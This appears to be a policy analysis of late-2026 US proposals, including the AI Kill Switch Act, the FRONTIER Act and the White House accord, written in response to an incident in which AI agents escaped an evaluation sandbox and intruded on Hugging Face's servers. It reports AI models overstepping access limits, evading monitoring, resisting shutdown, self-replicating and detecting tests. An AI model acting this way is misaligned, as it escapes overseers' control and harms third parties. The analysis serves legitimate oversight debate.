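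The sponsors' announcement describes a power to shut down systems "that can cause catastrophic harm". That phrase appears nowhere in the bill. The secretary must instead determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
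- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the deaths and economic damage come close to what most people would call catastrophic, and even those thresholds are far below California's, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The examples of loss of control include a system altering its safety restrictions without permission, so a coding agent that turns off a permission check to finish a job could qualify. But the secretary could order a shutdown only after an incident, not just because a model seemed dangerous.

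In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) describes a shutdown as a last resort, to be used "only when nothing less will do". The bill requires the secretary's order to be proportionate to the incident, but it doesn't require officials to try milder measures first.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. That is a very long time if a model has copied itself onto outside machines. If the number of copies doubled daily, a rate within the range that Zhou and Freeman expected for replicators on household devices, one copy would become about 33,000 (2^15) by the deadline. A responsible company would tell the government sooner, but the deadline is most needed for companies that wouldn't.

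### Testing the switch

In the July intrusion, the models broke out of OpenAI's sandbox while still running on its machines. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* points out that this happened during a deliberate evaluation and would therefore "fall outside the law entirely". That is probably right. The exemption for red-teaming may not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's sandbox turned out not to be. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", with no such condition. HotHardware defends the exemption by arguing that nobody wants to punish companies for stress-testing their models. That justifies exempting what a model does inside a test, but it is a poor reason to exempt what the model does to another company after getting out.

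The testing exemption might not have protected OpenAI two months earlier, because the trouble began in training, which is arguably not testing. A team noticed the forbidden internet access around May 26. If the bill had been law and had covered the models involved, OpenAI would have had to report that access by about June 10, a month before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A report then could have helped more than a kill switch. OpenAI could already stop its models in July, and did so five and a half hours after its monitoring tool raised the alert, but it had not understood earlier that it needed to. A stricter duty might still have helped it find every running version of the research model in fewer than ten days.

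One of the bill's better provisions lists a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of loss of control, so the secretary could act before a copy escaped the developer's systems. Once a copy was running on somebody else's hardware, however, the order would go to a developer that could not obey it. The bill gives DHS no general power over the cloud providers, network operators and payment firms that might be able to act.

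In practice, the bill does not cover open-weight models. Lieu said in a CNBC interview, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that the bill as written would not affect them because people who download a model can change it however they like. Someone running a model at home would not have $500 million in revenue, and the original developer could not reach that copy. Lieu has left open the possibility of including such models in an alert system later. This is a large omission because the models that have copied themselves in published tests, at Fudan University and at Palisade Research, were all open-weight. Those models copied themselves when somebody supplied the files, while the models the bill covers have not yet shown they can take their own weights.

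The sponsors' claim that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents" is mostly wrong for the intrusion. It is also doubtful for the Anthropic episode, because it is not clear that the bill covers researchers finding a way around a model's safeguards. Lieu's complaint that officials had to invent a procedure in an emergency is fair. His bill supplies a procedure, but officials probably could not have used it in either emergency he cites.

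### Supporters, critics and a single objection in the Senate

AI safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, backed the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made a commercial argument for it, predicting that developers able to shut down their agents would win customers their competitors couldn't. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill "a great step" but said that superintelligence would require more.

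The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* objects that science fiction inspired the bill. Journalists did connect the two, and Yona's legal explainer, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, opens with the *Terminator* films. But no document or testimony ties the drafting to a film, and the export controls and the vetoed California bill are more obvious sources. A bill can resemble a film plot because both concern a machine that resists shutdown, which researchers also test for.

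A more practical worry is who would control the switch. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The homeland security secretary is a political appointee, the definition of loss of control is broad, and a company would have to obey while it appealed, so an administration in a dispute with a developer could easily find an incident to act on. Other governments have a similar worry. Politico noted that, the day before the bill was introduced, Reuters had reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against talk abroad of a "kill switch" on American technology.

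In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed his own AI Emergency Button Act. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, reported that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it on September 16. Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, so the Senate never voted on the bill, though the headline of The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) makes it sound as if it did. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how many senators want a switch.

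Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. He wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and will control the chamber from January, so he could reintroduce the bill then with a better chance of a hearing.

### Remedies for other culprits

Lieu treats the models' persistence as the main problem. In his August article he wrote that they "will stop at nothing to complete a task", and he did not mention that OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. Other politicians blamed somebody or something else for the same event.

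Hawley blamed OpenAI, and in September he wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, to announce an investigation and ask 16 questions. He called the test and the company's failure to act on what it had found "reckless", according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On September 30 Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack others.

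Hawley used the phrase "AI models going rogue" in the same letter. Critics such as Higgins and Khlaaf had feared that the word "rogue" would let companies avoid responsibility, but Hawley still tried to hold them accountable. The word may nonetheless soften other people's judgment of OpenAI.

The witnesses disagreed more about what to do first than about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, partly in protest, and now runs the AI Futures Project. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he expected future swarms to be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He wanted developers to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they spend on safety research. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked for independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development, because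 models increasingly detect when somebody is testing them. These proposals are mainly meant to find problems early, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law from the 1980s, so that people could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. The act already lets victims sue a person who violates it, but, as in the Morris case, it generally requires deliberate access, which would be hard to show against OpenAI. Ohm also proposed strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths, which would make a developer pay even if it had been careful and remove the need to argue over whether the machine or the company was at fault. Strict liability would not have applied to Hugging Face's losses, because nobody was physically injured.

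Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, one Democrat and two Republicans, were meanwhile negotiating a broader safety bill. Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails". LaCasse's headline attributes Congress's attention to "autonomous cyberattacks", but the people close to the talks whom he cites said the main reason was the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had complained about companies racing one another. The talks seemed to offer the only realistic chance of a law before the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described that chance as essentially gone by September 16, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that senators did not expect any of the bills then under discussion to advance.

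The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, addresses weak outside scrutiny through transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reports. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), is stamped July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, but grew out of a draft the sponsors published in June. Its list of critical safety incidents closely follows California's, except that a loss of control counts even if it injures nobody. Only the item about models deceiving their developers has an exemption for tests, and only for tests designed to bring out deception. This bill could therefore cover an incident like July's more easily than Lieu's bill could, if officials were willing to call it a loss of control.

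As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own duties in those areas. In November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but the new bill text had not appeared by the end of the month. California has continued to legislate, though neither of the two bills Newsom signed in September requires a kill switch. Under SB 813, the state will designate independent organisations to assess new models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

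### The White House accord

The administration preferred to rely on companies' promises. On September 29, Trump met AI executives and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a decision to stick with self-regulation, built on internal controls and independent audits. This approach assumes that the weakness lies in how companies manage themselves and that they can fix it.

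The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The accord and its deadlines remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

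An internal monitoring team would have helped in July only if it had the authority to stop a test. OpenAI's staff had traced the June alert to the agents' message board but let the run continue. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about advanced AI unanswered. One is what happens to a company that breaks its promise.

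### A ban, and two international steps

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar blame the effort to build ever more capable AI. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A pause might have prevented the July intrusion by stopping the research model from being built, although that model was far from superintelligent. A November article in Reason magazine argued that the ban would criminalize some of today's AI. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

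| Measure | Main culprit | Remedy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A deployed model out of control | Shutdown capability and federal orders | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A model out of control | Kill switch | Blocked by one senator in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Too little outside scrutiny | Disclosure, audits and incident reports | Introduced; sponsors reconsidering its effect on state laws |
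| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Models released without government testing | Federal evaluation | Not enacted |
| Hawley–Murphy plan | Companies whose agents hack others | Civil and criminal penalties | Announced, not enacted |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks | Companies racing one another | Safety "guardrails" | No law |
| White House accord | Weak management inside companies | Voluntary controls and audits | Signed; first deadlines December 31 |
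| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The technology itself | Ban and pause | Introduced, not enacted |

A channel between the United States and China for AI incidents may be the most useful step abroad and one of the least developed. Axios reported in September that the two countries had agreed to set one up and to hold talks on AI. Players in RAND's exercise had wanted a similar back channel. It could help a government find out quickly that an attack came from a runaway agent rather than a rival state. In November Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

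On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the technology news site The Next Web, they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Whether fear lets large firms write the rules

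Hawley made the best-known version of this objection at his own hearing. He complained that AI executives warn that their product is out of control and then ask for regulation, "except that they want to write all the regulations". He was particularly angry that companies had lobbied for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Frightened legislators could grant the exemption because coordination between companies sounds like a safety measure.

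Some evidence supports his suspicion. On September 9, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation. In its published strategy, the company asks for mandatory national requirements, but also for "industry-led standards". Three weeks later, six large companies signed an accord under which they hire their own auditors. The accord is the only new federal measure of the autumn to have taken effect, while the bills with penalties have stalled.

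The companies got a voluntary system largely because the people in charge were not frightened enough to want anything stronger. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), the politicians who take the danger most seriously are pressing for compulsory rules. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX" two weeks before he published the accord, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation.

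Fear has also led to proposals that large firms have good reason to dislike. The Hawley–Murphy plan would expose them to criminal penalties, and Lieu's revenue threshold exempts small competitors, whereas a dominant firm would want regulation to cover them too. A company's support for a rule is a reason to read the details, especially who chooses the inspector and who can punish a failure. Under the accord, the company chooses the auditor and nobody can punish it. Under Lieu's bill, DHS would check compliance with its orders and could fine the company, and under California's SB 813 the state will choose who is qualified to assess models. The objection is therefore strong against the accord and much weaker against the other two.

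### What the intrusion started, hurried or renamed

Hawley's investigation is the clearest case of the intrusion putting something new on the agenda, and the liability plan is the next clearest. His letter names Hugging Face, and the plan's proposed penalties fit what happened there. The details that made OpenAI look careless seem to have mattered more than the headlines about a rogue machine. Hawley wrote in September, after OpenAI's August report revealed that staff had noticed warnings and let the tests continue, which he called reckless.

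The July intrusion probably hurried the Kill Switch Act by giving its sponsors a reason to introduce it that week and reporters a reason to cover it. It did not start the bill, and it doesn't appear to have changed the provisions. The bill still exempts testing, even though the intrusion happened during a test, and a sponsor writing in response to it would probably have noticed that problem. The intrusion also revived the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. In September the two senators demanded a vote on the year-old bill, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger.

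The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act also borrowed language used about the incident. Their announcement says a model "went rogue" and "escaped", though the bill itself does not use the word "rogue". Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) mentioned "Terminator" fears in its headline about Kennedy's proposal. Such wording may have attracted attention, but there has not yet been a vote that it could have affected.

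It is harder to tell what prompted the White House accord. The June order had already committed the administration to a voluntary framework, and by the end of September the intrusion, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's forecast had all added pressure. Dated drafts might show whether the audits or internal teams were added after July. The administration has been slow to publish such papers. In September more than two dozen advocates asked it to release the framework that followed from the June order, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.
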